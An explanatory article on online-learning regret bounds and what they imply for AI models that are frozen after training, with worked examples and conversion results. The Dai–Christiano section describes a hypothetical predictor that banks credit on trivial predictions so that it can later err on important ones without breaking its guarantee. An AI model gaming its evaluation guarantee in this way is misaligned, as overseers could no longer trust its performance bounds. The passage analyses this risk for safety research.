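# Online-learning guarantees and AI models that are trained, frozen and served

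## Regret bounds and the practice of freezing models

Online learning, a branch of machine learning theory, studies algorithms that make a sequence of decisions and learn from the outcome of each before making the next. Its best-known results are regret bounds, which guarantee that, over a long run, such an algorithm loses little more than it would have by sticking to the best single option from the start. These guarantees require few assumptions about the data, but they require the algorithm to keep learning. Most AI models in use today do not learn this way. Their developers train and test them, then fix their parameters before deploying them.

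The idea of regret is older than machine learning. In *Online Learning*, Orabona (2019) traces it to the statistician Leonard Savage, who in 1951 proposed judging a decision by how far it falls short of the best one available. Savage disliked the word "regret", which he found "charged with emotion". In 1957, James Hannan extended the idea from a single decision to a long series of them, the form used now.

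### The online protocol

An online learner works in rounds. Hoi, Sahoo and colleagues (2018), in *Online Learning*, a survey of the field, use a spam filter as their example:

1. An email arrives.
2. The filter predicts "spam" or "not spam".
3. The true label arrives, and the filter incurs a loss if the prediction was bad.
4. The filter adjusts its parameters in the light of that loss, and the next email comes in.

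At each round t, the learner picks an option xₜ, a loss function ℓₜ assigns that option a number (here always between 0 and 1), and the learner receives feedback and updates. This repeats for T rounds. For an AI service, one round could be one user request. *Adversarial Online Learning with Temporal Feedback Graphs* (2024) formally defines a learning algorithm as a collection of functions, one for each round, that each take all the losses so far and return the next action.

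How much a learner can learn from a round depends on the feedback. With full feedback, it receives the loss of every option. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives the stock market as an example, since the next day's prices show how any other portfolio would have done. With bandit feedback, the learner receives only the loss of the option it chose, just as a doctor who gives a patient one treatment does not find out how the others would have worked. The learner therefore has to explore, sometimes choosing an option that looks worse, because it gets no data on options it never tries. A deployed chatbot would be closer to the bandit case, because the user may react to the answer shown, but nobody rates the answers the model did not give.

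The theory also distinguishes random data, which are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, from adversarial data. Adversarial data can be any sequence, including one that an opponent has built to make the learner fail. Spam is again a fair example of adversarial data, since spammers rewrite their messages to get past the filter, and tomorrow's spam may not resemble today's.

An adversary may fix all the losses before the first round or choose them during the game in response to the learner. *Experts with Lower-Bounded Loss Feedback* (2020) points out that regret is a much clearer benchmark in the first case. If the losses depend on the learner's choices, different choices would have led to different losses, which the record of the game does not show.

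### Regret and the comparator

Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of a fixed alternative u:

Regret = [ℓ₁(x₁) + ℓ₂(x₂) + … + ℓ_T(x_T)] − [ℓ₁(u) + ℓ₂(u) + … + ℓ_T(u)]

The alternative u is the comparator, an option or predictor that somebody could have used in every round. Usually u is the one with the smallest total loss in hindsight. The learner does not need to know which one that is. Orabona calls an algorithm "no-regret" if its regret grows more slowly than T, so that the average regret per round shrinks towards zero or below. The label is a little misleading, because total regret may keep growing forever.

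The same book illustrates this with a guessing game. In each round an opponent picks a secret number between 0 and 1, the player guesses it, and the player's loss is the squared difference. The best fixed guess in hindsight is the average of all the opponent's numbers. The player cannot know that average in advance, but can guess the average of the numbers seen so far. A new number in round t moves this running average by at most 1/t, so the player's total loss stays close to that of the best fixed guess. Orabona proves that the regret after T rounds is at most 4 + 4 ln T whatever the opponent does, or about 59 over a million rounds. The proof doesn't require the future to resemble the past, but it does require the player to revise the guess after every round.

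Regret is a relative measure, so a learner with zero regret still performs badly if every option is bad. Regret is also a sum over the whole run, so a regret bound alone puts no useful limit on the loss in any particular round.

### The Hedge bound

For N options with full feedback, the standard algorithm is Hedge, also called exponential weights. It keeps a running total L(i) of the losses of each option i and picks option i with probability proportional to exp(−η L(i)). The learning rate η sets how strongly the algorithm favours the options with the smallest totals.

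Follow the leader, the rule of picking the option with the smallest total loss so far, can fail badly. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues, 2013) describes two options whose losses alternate so that the leader changes every round. The rule picks the wrong option almost every time, and its regret over T rounds is about T/2. Hedge avoids this by spreading its choices across the options.

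If all losses lie between 0 and 1 and η = √(8 ln N / T), the expected regret of Hedge is at most

√(T ln N / 2).

The derivation in de Rooij and colleagues is short. They compare Hedge's expected loss in each round with a slightly smaller quantity, the mix loss, which is −(1/η) times the logarithm of the average of exp(−η × loss) over the options, weighted by Hedge's probabilities. Mix losses are convenient because their sum over all rounds collapses into one expression in the final totals. That expression exceeds the total loss of the best option by at most (ln N)/η. In each round, Hedge's expected loss exceeds the mix loss by at most η/8. Together:

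Regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

The first term is large when η is small, because the learner is slow to drop bad options. The second term grows with η, because the learner overreacts to single rounds. The value of η given above makes the two terms equal, and their sum is then the bound.

For N = 1,000 options and T = 1,000,000 rounds, the natural logarithm of N is about 6.91, so the regret bound is roughly the square root of 3,454,000, or about 1,860 in total and 0.002 a round. If the best option errs in 5% of rounds, it makes 50,000 errors, and Hedge makes at most about 51,860 in expectation, an error rate of about 5.2%. If the best option errs in 40% of rounds, Hedge's expected error rate is at most about 40.2%.

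The number of options affects the bound much less than the number of rounds does. Having a million options instead of a thousand raises the bound only to about 2,630. But over 100 rounds with a thousand options, the formula allows an average regret of 0.19 a round, which is a weak guarantee.

In the worst case, no algorithm can do substantially better than this. Seldin gives the standard argument. If every loss is an independent fair coin flip, any algorithm's expected loss is T/2. Regret compares this with the loss of the luckiest of the N options, picked in hindsight, which will be lower by about √(T ln N / 2) when N and T are large.

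Other settings change the price:

- **Unknown T.** The value of η above depends on the length of the run. A version of Hedge whose learning rate shrinks over time does without that knowledge, and its bound is larger by a factor of √2.
- **Bandit feedback.** Seldin's bound for EXP3, the counterpart of Hedge for this case, is √(2NT ln N). In the example that is about 117,500, or 0.12 a round.
- **Random data.** Here learning is easier. Against the option that is best on average, follow the leader with full feedback has a regret that stops growing with T altogether. With bandit feedback, an algorithm called UCB1 keeps regret to the order of ln T.

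### How developers train, freeze and serve a model

A large language model is a network with billions of numerical parameters, called weights. The developer first trains the network to predict text from a very large collection, changing the weights slightly after each batch of examples. It then trains the model further on sample conversations, people's ratings of answers, and tasks whose results a computer can check. Next, the developer evaluates the model for ability and safety. If the results are acceptable, it releases that version under a name and copies it to its servers.

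Serving a model means running it on users' requests. A server computes an answer from the weights and the text of the request, without changing the weights. Developers may keep the exchange and use it to train a later model, but the one in service stays the same. Textbooks call this batch learning, in which a model is deployed, as Hoi and colleagues write, "without (or seldom) performing any update afterwards".

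The companies' documentation confirms the practice. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the company does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID, such as claude-opus-5, and gives each updated version a new ID. Google says only that its stable Gemini models "usually don't change", and it advises most production applications to use a specific stable model.

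Some model names are aliases, and the model an alias refers to can change. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists gpt-5.6 as an alias that routes requests to the model gpt-5.6-sol, and for some of its older models Anthropic offers aliases that resolve to the most recent snapshot. When an alias's target changes, one frozen version replaces another, and neither learns anything from the switch.

Developers have good reasons to freeze models. One is that test results apply to the version tested. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic publishes safety evaluations for Claude Sonnet 5.5, including one that uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 political topics. If the weights changed every night, the company would have to repeat such tests daily or trust that the old results still held. Customers who build on a model also want stability, and Anthropic's *Models overview* recommended using specific versions in production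 for consistent behaviour.

Another reason to freeze a model is that training a large one takes a great deal of computing power. New training can also damage what a network learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. And if a model learned from all its users, hostile ones could feed it data chosen to corrupt it. Some production systems do update their weights from use, but large language models are normally frozen.

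A frozen model can have its own guarantee that, under the right conditions, its error on test data is a good estimate of its error on new data. Seldin stresses that this depends on the new data coming from the same distribution as the old, and that deployment itself can break this condition. For example, if a model predicts congestion on a network link and operators reroute traffic based on its predictions, those predictions no longer hold. The Hedge bound doesn't assume that the distribution stays the same, which is a large part of its appeal.

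### Frozen weights and frozen policies

A model with frozen weights can still change its behaviour through in-context learning. Suppose a user tells a chat model that it has mistranslated a key term in a contract, and the model uses the right term in the next clause. The model's output depends on its context as well as its weights, and the context, which is the text the model receives along with each new message, now includes the correction. When the session ends and the system clears the context, the correction is lost, and the next user gets the old mistranslation.

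Frozen weights are therefore different from a frozen policy. The weights are frozen if the model's parameters no longer change. The policy is frozen if the whole rule from current input to output no longer changes, so that earlier rounds do not affect the answer to the present request. Within a session, the chat model in the example has frozen weights but not a frozen policy. Across sessions, its policy is also frozen if it has no memory.

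A program that never changes can still have a regret bound, provided that it has access to a record of past losses and uses it well. Hedge, for example, uses the same formula in every round, and in the simplest version the same learning rate. Everything it learns is in the N running totals. If the totals were erased after every round, Hedge would pick options uniformly at random forever. If they were no longer updated after round 1,000, its policy would be frozen from then on. The definition in *Adversarial Online Learning with Temporal Feedback Graphs* requires only a function from past losses to the next action, so the losses can be stored anywhere.

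Anthropic warns that the machinery around a fixed model can change, including the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic, and that small differences in behaviour sometimes follow. Such a system is not perfectly frozen, but it is learning only if engineers make those changes in response to how well it has performed.

### The argument from freezing

Put the theory next to the practice and a short argument suggests itself:

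1. Regret bounds cover only agents that learn from their own use.
2. Deployed AI models do not learn from their own use.
3. Therefore, regret bounds imply nothing about deployed AI models.

Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi, who co-wrote a standard text on the subject, supports the first premise in his foreword to Orabona's book. He explains that regret measures a learning algorithm as it runs on a sequence of data, not the static model left after training. The second premise rests on the kind of documentation just described. If the argument is sound, it also undercuts any alignment argument that applies a regret bound to a released model.

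Both premises can be challenged, however. Against the first, one could argue that a guarantee about the learning phase carries over to the model it produces. Online-to-batch conversion proves a result of this kind by turning a regret bound on a stream of data into an error bound for one fixed predictor. Simple regret might also provide such a guarantee, since it ignores losses during exploration and measures only the expected shortfall of the option chosen afterwards. Some algorithms also keep regret low while rarely updating, so they resemble a company that releases a new version every few months much more closely than Hedge does.

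One could deny the second premise by arguing that deployed models do learn from use, but not in their weights. They might learn within a session, through the context, or across sessions, if the system stores notes on past cases and retrieves them later. One could also count the series of model versions as a single agent. If a developer trains each version on records of how people used the last one, the series learns from use even though no single version learns from its own use. The second premise is also false of any system that updates its weights from use.

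Refuting the second premise would not by itself show that the Hedge bound applies. A system can adapt to its users badly, and a regret bound requires a proof that the system's losses stay close to the comparator's.

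## What a regret bound says once learning has stopped

When developers freeze an online learner, its regret bound still holds for the rounds in which it was learning. How much it can lose afterwards depends on how much it still had to learn when the updates stopped. For one of the simplest online algorithms, we can count this exactly.

### Halving, live and frozen

Suppose a learner must answer a series of yes-or-no questions and has a list of 1,024 candidate rules for doing so, called hypotheses. One of them is always right, but the learner doesn't know which. Shalev-Shwartz (2012), in *Online Learning and Online Convex Optimization*, describes an algorithm for this case called Halving:

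1. A question arrives, and every hypothesis still on the list votes yes or no.
2. The learner gives the majority's answer.
3. The correct answer arrives, and the learner strikes off every hypothesis that voted wrongly.

Each time the learner makes a mistake, at least half of the remaining hypotheses voted wrongly, and the learner removes them. Ten halvings reduce 1,024 hypotheses to one, and the learner never removes the correct one, so it makes at most 10 mistakes, however long the run and whatever the questions. A learner that follows any one surviving hypothesis instead of the majority vote may eliminate only one per mistake, and can make 1,023 mistakes. Since the best hypothesis makes no mistakes, the learner's regret equals the number of mistakes it makes.

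Suppose a developer trains the learner this way and then freezes it, so that the same hypotheses keep voting. If the learner made 10 mistakes in training, only the correct hypothesis is left. Freezing is harmless in that case, because no further update could improve the answers.

If the learner made 7 mistakes in training, up to 8 hypotheses may be left. If 5 of those 8 are wrong about a question that never came up in training, the frozen learner gets it wrong by a vote of 5 to 3 every time, so it makes a million mistakes if users ask the question a million times. A live learner gets it wrong once and eliminates those 5 hypotheses. With 3 left, it can make at most one more mistake on other questions. Even in the worst case, where the list shrinks from 8 to 4 to 2 to 1, the live learner makes 3 more mistakes in total.

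Freezing after 7 mistakes could also be harmless. Correct answers shorten the list of hypotheses too, by eliminating the outvoted minority, so only one may be left by then. The developer can't tell which case applies from the mistake bound alone. Krishnamurthy (2017) points out in *Lecture 14* that the bound limits the total number of mistakes without giving a time after which they stop. An adversary could ask easy questions for the first half of the run and hard ones for the second. A learner with a perfect training record may therefore have all 10 mistakes still to come, and if its developer has frozen it, the limit of 10 no longer applies. A perfect record is much better evidence under the extra assumption that the distribution of questions stays the same.

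### Dai and Christiano on "missing" regret

The AI alignment writers Wei Dai and Paul Christiano discussed this problem in an online exchange about iterated amplification, Christiano's proposal for training AI systems in stages. At each stage, a person and copies of the current system together oversee the training of the next. Christiano wanted to base the argument for his proposal on online guarantees because the tasks such a system faces will change over time. In Arbital's *Online guarantees and AI control*, he writes that guarantees that assume a fixed distribution are almost impossible to use rigorously in realistic settings.

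Dai asked whether a good online guarantee would make a system immune to distribution shift. Christiano said it would not, because the guarantee is about average performance over a long sequence of trials. A system trained for a while and then deployed could perform arbitrarily badly until someone gave it corrective data, and correcting it would generally be impossible after a catastrophic failure.

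Dai then suggested using up the regret during training. If the regret bound grows like √T and a system has already incurred all the regret the bound allows, hardly any is left for later. After deployment, it should lose no more than about 1/√T per round, whatever inputs it receives. The Halving learner after 10 mistakes is the ideal case.

Christiano agreed that the reasoning made sense but called the plan "extremely infeasible". Developers would need to know their model's exact regret bound, and they don't. They would also need perfect adversarial training (training on inputs chosen to make the model fail) to find every mistake the model could make.

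Dai replied that without this he had trouble seeing how to use the bound. If a model's regret at some point is 1,000 below the provable limit, it could answer the next 1,000 questions wrongly without violating the bound. Christiano accepted this too, but his argument needed only good average performance, so one would run the task 1,001 times, which would probably still be a tiny fraction of the training.

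This answer works while training continues. Dai still worried that the "missing" regret might occur at any time after deployment, when the inputs change, and that the developers would then have to provide more human feedback. People may be much slower than the AI systems they oversee, in which case a developer would have to fall behind competitors or continue without enough feedback. Christiano agreed that this could happen and said it was true of any machine learning system, although an unaligned one could get its new training data directly from the world. He was fairly optimistic that the parts trained with human help could learn enough to cope with arbitrary inputs. If they couldn't, he was unsure whether anything could be done formally.

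Christiano's own essay on Arbital contains a more extreme version of Dai's point. It describes a predictor that is guaranteed to do as well overall as any human strategy, and that can also predict some trivial detail that looks random to people. Each time it gets the detail right, it gains a point over the human comparator. With enough of a lead, it can later make completely wrong predictions about things that matter and still have a total as good as the human's. Christiano thought this behaviour would be very unnatural. To exclude it, he proposed adding simple modifications of the predictor to the comparators, such as a team in which a person consults the predictor but relies on human judgement for important decisions. He found this solution unsatisfying.

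The example is about how regret adds up, so it also applies to learners that are still updating. But it weakens one natural reason for trusting a frozen model, which is that it did better in training than the bound required. Doing better in training only means that the bound allows larger losses later.

### Testing the 1/√T argument

Dai's figure is about right for a learner that keeps updating. With 1,000 options, the version of Hedge that works without knowing the length of the run has regret of at most √(T ln 1,000) after T rounds. That bound is about 2,628 after a million rounds and 3,717 after two million. If the learner's regret against some option reaches 2,628 in the first million rounds, it can grow by at most 1,089 in the second million. That is about 0.001 a round, about the same as 1/√T for T = 1,000,000.

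If the developer freezes Hedge after the first million rounds, this limit no longer applies, because the proof relies on Hedge updating in every round. Suppose that when it is frozen, Hedge picks the option in question, A, half the time and another option, B, the other half, and that from then on A never errs and B always does. If Hedge were still updating, it would soon stop picking B. The frozen version keeps picking B half the time and loses about 500,000 over the next million rounds, even though it had already incurred all the regret against A that the bound allows, as Dai proposed.

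The plan works for Halving because a learner that has made all 10 mistakes has identified the correct hypothesis. Hedge can accumulate large regret on coin flips without identifying anything, because past flips don't help predict which option will do better next.

The argument has another gap, even for a learner that is still updating. Its regret may have reached the bound against one option but be far below it against another. Suppose option C lost 400,000 more than the learner did in training. If the world then changes and C becomes the best option, the learner can lose over 400,000 more than C after the change before it violates the bound on the whole run. Hedge can be this slow to adapt because it chooses by total losses, and the other options' totals take a long time to reach C's. So the bound does not protect against distribution shift in the sense Dai first asked about, though a learner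 that keeps updating does eventually recover.

### What a frozen policy loses

One defence of freezing is that the comparator is frozen too. If a developer happened to deploy the best fixed policy, that policy would have zero regret for ever, without any updates.

If a frozen policy does worse than the best one by some average amount per round, its regret after T rounds is that amount multiplied by T. With a gap of 0.01, or one extra error per hundred requests, the policy makes 10 million extra errors over a billion requests. By comparison, the regret bound for Hedge with 1,000 options over a billion rounds is about 59,000.

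Over short runs, however, the frozen model comes out ahead. After 10,000 rounds it has lost 100, while the Hedge bound allows 186. The two are equal when

gap × T = √(T ln N / 2), which gives T = ln N / (2 × gap²).

For a gap of 0.01 and N = 1,000, that is about 34,500 rounds. Below this number, the frozen model does better than the bound promises for Hedge. With bandit feedback, the same calculation with the EXP3 bound gives T = 2N ln N / gap², which is 4,000 times as long:

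| Gap per round | Break-even with full feedback (Hedge) | Break-even with bandit feedback (EXP3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 345 rounds | 1.4 million rounds |
| 0.01 | 34,500 rounds | 138 million rounds |
| 0.001 | 3.5 million rounds | 14 billion rounds |

The bandit column is closer to a deployed chatbot's situation. A popular chatbot may well answer 138 million requests before its developer replaces it, but a specialised tool in a single hospital probably never will. For such a tool, a well-trained frozen model could be the better choice even by the theory's own standard.

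The comparison is somewhat unfair to both sides. It sets an assumed gap for the frozen model against a worst-case bound for the live learner, which will often do much better than its bound. The frozen model's gap is also not guaranteed to stay at 0.01, because it is an average over the requests the model serves, measured against the policy that turns out best on those requests. A distribution shift can raise the gap, and a frozen policy cannot adapt to lower it again. The gap is 1 for the frozen Halving learner with the repeated question.

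A developer could also make the frozen model one of Hedge's 1,000 options. Whatever the data, Hedge's expected total loss over a billion rounds would then be at most about 59,000 more than the frozen model's. If full feedback is available, continuing to learn therefore adds little to the expected total loss at worst, and it protects against the frozen model doing much worse than another option. This calculation leaves out the effort of testing a system whose behaviour keeps changing.

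### When no fixed policy is good enough

These regret bounds compare the learner with the best fixed policy, which may itself do poorly in a changing world. A fixed policy can handle changes that are visible in the input, because it can give different answers to different inputs. It can do poorly when the right answer to the same input changes, as with "Who is the prime minister?" Christiano's argument in the exchange with Dai allowed the task to change over time only if a single model would succeed on the whole sequence.

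*Adaptive Regret for Control of Time-Varying Dynamics* (Gradu, Hazan and Minasyan, 2020) gives an example in which this condition fails. One loss function applies for the first half of the run and another for the second. The best fixed decision is then a compromise that may lose a constant amount per round, and switching decisions halfway would be better.

In Orabona's guessing game, a player guesses a secret number each round and loses the squared error. If the number is 0 for 500,000 rounds and then 1 for another 500,000, the best fixed guess is 0.5, with a loss of 0.25 a round, or 250,000 in total. A player who always guesses the average so far also loses about 250,000, and their regret is less than 1 over the million rounds, which is excellent by the usual standard. But after the change, this player's guess rises so slowly that it only reaches 0.5 after half a million 1s in a row. A player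 who repeated the previous number each round would have lost almost nothing.

The player in this example learns in every round but still fails to adapt. Lu and Hazan (2022), in *On the Computational Efficiency of Adaptive and Dynamic Regret Minimization*, warn that algorithms built to minimise ordinary regret may converge to a fixed decision. *Less Regret via Online Conditioning* (2010) likewise describes the comparison with a single fixed solution as a weakness of standard regret bounds. A player must keep updating in a changing world, but low regret does not show that its updates follow the changes well.

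Dynamic regret is a stricter standard, because its comparator may change from round to round:

Dynamic regret = [ℓ₁(x₁) + ℓ₂(x₂) + … + ℓ_T(x_T)] − [ℓ₁(u₁) + ℓ₂(u₂) + … + ℓ_T(u_T)]

If all the u's are the same, dynamic regret is ordinary regret, which Orabona calls static regret. If the comparator guesses 0 in the first half of the game and 1 in the second, its loss is zero, and the averaging player's dynamic regret is about 250,000.

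No algorithm can keep dynamic regret low against every possible comparator. If a fair coin flip sets each secret number to 0 or 1, a comparator chosen in hindsight matches every flip, while no player can expect to lose less than 0.25 a round. *Adaptivity and Non-stationarity* (2021) explains that useful bounds therefore need some limit on how much the comparators or the losses change. The most common measure is the path length P, which Martin Zinkevich introduced in 2003. It is the total distance the comparator moves over the run. In the guessing game with one switch, P is 1.

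Zinkevich analysed online gradient descent, which after each round moves the current choice a small step in the direction that would have reduced the last loss. Over T rounds with path length P, its dynamic regret is of the order of √T × (1 + P). *Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments* (2018) improved this to the order of √(T × (1 + P)). For a million rounds and a path length of 100, ignoring constants, the figure falls from 101,000 to about 10,000. *Bandit Convex Optimization in Non-stationary Environments* (2019) reports a lower bound showing that no algorithm can improve on this order in general.

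The improved algorithm does not need to know the path length in advance. It runs several copies of gradient descent with different step sizes and averages their choices. The weights favour the copies that have done well, much as Hedge does with its options. With the constants in Orabona's version, the algorithm needs 13 copies for the guessing game over a million rounds, and its dynamic regret against the comparator that switches once is at most about 9,800, compared with 250,000 for the averaging player.

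A related measure, adaptive regret, is the largest regret over any unbroken stretch of rounds, compared with the best fixed choice for that stretch. Gradu and colleagues favour it because it requires no model of how the environment changes. The averaging player also does badly on this measure, because over the second half alone the best fixed guess is 1, which has zero loss. Repeatedly starting new copies of the learner can keep adaptive regret low, because there is always one whose record isn't dominated by old data. In an efficient version that Orabona describes, about 20 copies are running by the millionth round.

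By these standards, freezing looks worse than it does under ordinary regret. A player frozen halfway through the guessing game guesses 0 for the rest of the run and loses 500,000. The regret is 250,000 against the best fixed guess and 500,000 against the comparator that switches. Because that comparator switches, freezing can no longer be defended on the grounds that the comparator is frozen too. A single update could avoid most of the loss without constant learning. If someone replaced the frozen guess with 1 a thousand rounds after the change, and then froze it again, the total loss would be about 1,000.

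## Turning an online guarantee into one for a fixed model

In the examples so far, freezing does the most damage when the data change afterwards. If the data a frozen model receives come from the same distribution as its training data, a regret bound still limits its error. The proof, called online-to-batch conversion, is short.

### Online-to-batch conversion

Suppose a developer draws T examples independently from one distribution and runs an online learner on them, one example per round. Call the predictor that the learner uses in round t "version t". For Halving, this is the majority vote of the hypotheses left after t − 1 questions. A version's error is its expected loss on a new example from the same distribution. Nobody can observe this error directly, but the regret bound limits it:

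1. Version t depends only on the first t − 1 examples. Example t is as new to it as any future request, so its loss on example t is an unbiased estimate of its error (right on average, neither too high nor too low).
2. Summed over all rounds, the learner's expected total loss therefore equals the expected sum of the errors of its T versions.
3. The learner's total loss is at most the total loss of any comparator u plus the regret bound. The expected total loss of u is T times its error.
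4. Dividing by T, the average error of the versions is, in expectation, at most the error of u plus the regret bound divided by T.
5. If the developer picks one of the T versions at random and freezes it, its expected error equals this average.

With 1,000 options and a million examples, a frozen version of Hedge therefore has an expected error at most about 0.002 above that of the best option. Halving makes at most 10 mistakes and its best hypothesis makes none, so a version chosen at random from a run of 100,000 questions has an expected error of at most 10/100,000, or 0.01%. That version may still get certain questions wrong every time, but such questions are probably rare in the distribution.

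The random choice matters because the proof does not by itself cover the last version, which is the one developers usually release. A learner that predicted well for 999,999 rounds and then badly in the last round would add at most 1 to its regret. Sensible algorithms don't do this, and *Efficient Logistic Regression with Mixture of Sigmoids* (2026) mentions recent work that proves guarantees for the last version.

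Step 1 also requires the learner to use each example only once, because a version's loss on an example it has already learned from is usually too low to be a fair estimate of its error. Orabona warns that drawing repeatedly from the same sample minimises the error on that sample instead of the error on new data.

### Averaging, selecting and high-probability bounds

If the loss is convex in the learner's parameters, the developer can average the versions instead of picking one at random. Convexity means that the loss of two averaged sets of parameters is never higher than the average of their losses. In the guessing game, guesses of 0.2 and 0.8 each have a loss of 0.09 when the secret number is 0.5, while their average has a loss of zero. The same inequality holds for all T versions, so the bound applies to the single predictor made by averaging them.

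Neural networks are not convex in their weights, so averaging the weights of two good networks can produce a bad one. For example, a small network with two hidden units can reproduce its input x as max(x, 0) − max(−x, 0). Swapping the two units changes the weights but not the output. Averaging the original weights with the swapped ones makes every weight zero, so the averaged network outputs zero for every input.

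The random choice still works without convexity. Orabona describes a third method, which trains on half of the examples and freezes the version with the lowest loss on the other half. Developers do something similar when they save several versions during training and compare their test scores.

So far the bound is only on the expected error, and an unlucky sample could still produce a bad model. Orabona proves a stronger form for losses between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ,

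average error of the versions ≤ error of u + (regret bound)/T + 2√(2 ln(2/δ)/T).

The proof adds up the differences between each version's error and its observed loss. Each difference is zero on average given the past, and never larger than 1, so the running total is a martingale, like a gambler's winnings in a fair game. By the Hoeffding–Azuma inequality, this total exceeds √(2T ln(2/δ)) after T rounds with probability at most δ/2. The proof uses the inequality once for the learner and once for the comparator, which explains the factor of 2 in front of the root.

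For a million examples and 99% confidence, the last term is about 0.0065. Hedge's average excess error is then at most about 0.008. If the developer instead selects the version that does best on held-out data, Orabona's bound is roughly 0.04, mostly because any of the 500,000 candidates could score well by luck.

The confidence term can be much larger than the regret per round. In the guessing game, regret per round is at most 0.00006 after a million rounds, about a hundredth of the confidence term of 0.0065. *High-Probability Risk Bounds via Sequential Predictors* (2023) gives a modified algorithm that removes this imbalance for a class of curved losses that includes squared error on bounded numbers. Its excess error is of the order of (regret + a constant × ln(1/δ))/T.

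The usual regret bounds for gradient descent assume convex losses, so they don't cover the training of a deep network. But the first two steps of the conversion don't need a regret bound. If a developer goes through the data once and records each version's loss on the next example before training on it, the average of these losses estimates the average error of the versions. With a million examples, there is at most a 1% chance that the average error exceeds the estimate by more than about 0.003. The estimate doesn't show how the average error compares with that of the best possible network.

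A conversion can also produce a fixed starting point for further learning. *Provable Guarantees for Gradient-Based Meta-Learning* (Khodak, Balcan and Talwalkar, 2019) treats each task as a round and converts low average regret across tasks into a guarantee for new tasks. The proof also requires convex losses.

### Online-to-PAC conversion

Online-to-batch conversion applies to models that an online learner has produced. *Online-to-PAC Conversions* (Lugosi and Neu, 2023) uses regret bounds to analyse a model trained by any method. The paper bounds the generalization error, which is a model's error on new data minus its error on its training data. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the standard kind of guarantee for learning from random samples.

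They imagine a game with one round for each of the n training examples:

1. An imaginary online player picks a model, or a probability distribution over models, knowing only the earlier examples.
2. The next example sets the cost of every model, which is the model's loss on that example minus its expected loss on a new one.
3. The player pays the cost of its choice and sees the example.

Since the player chooses before seeing the example, its expected cost is zero in every round, whatever its strategy. The comparator is the model that the developer actually trained, which depends on all n examples. Suppose this model has an error of 1% on 100,000 training examples and 6% on new data. Its total cost in the game is then −5,000, so the player, with a total near zero, has a regret of about 5,000. If some online algorithm can guarantee a regret below 2,000 in this game, a gap of five percentage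 points is impossible, apart from a small allowance for luck. In general,

generalization error = regret/n − the player's average cost,

and the player's average cost is close to zero with high probability.

The proof needs only that a low-regret strategy exists, so nobody ever runs the player, and it may even know the true distribution of the data, which no real learner does. If the player uses Hedge, Lugosi and Neu recover a classic result known as a PAC-Bayesian bound. In place of ln N, this bound contains the relative entropy between the output of training and a distribution over models fixed before training. Relative entropy measures how much one distribution differs from another, so the bound is weak if the output of training differs greatly from the distribution fixed beforehand. The relative entropy can be infinite when training always produces one exact set of weights, and for such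 cases Lugosi and Neu derive other bounds that use a different measure of distance.

This approach suits large networks better than online-to-batch conversion does. Competing with the best of all possible networks is hard statistically and computationally, whereas the imaginary player has to compete only with the network that training produced. A low generalization error alone does not make a model good, but the developer can measure the training error and add the two to get the expected error on new data. Regret bounds can therefore imply something about a frozen model that never learned online, as long as the data in use resemble the training data. This contradicts the first premise of the argument from freezing.

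### When the data in use differ from the training data

One way to relax this assumption is to measure how far apart the two distributions are. Their total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

If losses lie between 0 and 1, a fixed model's expected loss rises by at most this distance from one distribution to the other. Turning the first distribution into the second means moving an amount of probability equal to the total variation distance from some inputs to others, and each unit moved can add at most 1 to the loss. Suppose 5% of the requests in use are of a kind that never came up in training, and the rest are as before. A model with a 2% error rate in training then has an error rate of at most 7% in use. Its excess error over the best comparator can rise by up to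 10 percentage points, because the model's error can rise by up to 5 points while the comparator's falls by up to 5.

The distance can be large because of differences that don't affect the model's errors. If every request in use contains the current date and no training example did, the distance is 1 and the bound is useless, even if the model ignores dates. In other cases the error rate does reach 100%, as it does for the frozen Halving learner on the repeated question.

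Another assumption is that the training examples are independent. Weather records are not, since rain today makes rain tomorrow more likely. But today's rain has little effect on the weather in six months, and data whose dependence fades over time like this are called mixing. *Generalization bounds for mixing processes via delayed online-to-PAC conversions* (Abélès, Clerico and Neu, 2024) extends the generalization game to such data by making the imaginary player wait several rounds for feedback. A longer delay leaves less dependence between the player's choice and its loss but makes low regret harder to achieve.

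Chatterjee, Mukherjee and Sethi (2024), in *Generalization Bounds for Dependent Data using Online-to-Batch Conversion*, reach a bound of the same order without the delay. They require the player's choices to change only slightly from round to round, as Hedge's do. If the data mix fast enough, dependence weakens the bound only slightly. But they acknowledge that there is no practical way to tell whether an unknown process mixes. Mixing data also settle into one long-run distribution, so neither result covers users whose requests keep drifting.

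### Good test results do not imply an online guarantee

A learner can do very well on random samples without any online guarantee, so the converse does not hold. The standard example is the class of threshold rules. Each rule has a cutoff between 0 and 1 and answers "yes" to numbers at or above it and "no" to numbers below.

Thresholds are easy to learn from random samples. The learner can answer "yes" to every number at least as large as the smallest "yes" example it has seen. It then errs on a new number only if that number is a "yes" and is smaller than every "yes" example. For n examples and one new number from the same distribution, the probability of an error is at most 1/(n + 1), so 999 examples are enough for an expected error of at most 0.1%.

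An adversary can make an online learner fail in every round when the task is to say whether a number between 0 and 1 is above an unknown cutoff. The adversary first asks about 0.5 and declares the learner's answer wrong. If the right answer is "no", the cutoff must lie above 0.5, and the adversary asks about 0.75 next. If it is "yes", the adversary asks about 0.25. It keeps halving the interval of possible cutoffs, so after any number of rounds some cutoff still agrees with all its answers. The best comparator has made no mistakes, while the learner has made one in every round. A learner that guesses at random would still be wrong in half the rounds on average.

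This depends on unlimited precision. If the numbers have only 20 binary digits, there are about a million distinct thresholds, and Halving makes at most 20 mistakes. Two measures capture the difference. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the rules in a class can label in every possible way, and a class is learnable from independent data exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force while keeping its labels consistent with some rule in the class. Thresholds have a VC dimension of 1 and an infinite Littlestone dimension.

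*Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) considers an intermediate setting. The inputs may come from any process, however strongly they depend on each other, but the learner has a simulator that generates sequences like the real ones. The correct labels come from one fixed rule, chosen before the inputs, so an adversary can't choose each label after seeing the learner's prediction.

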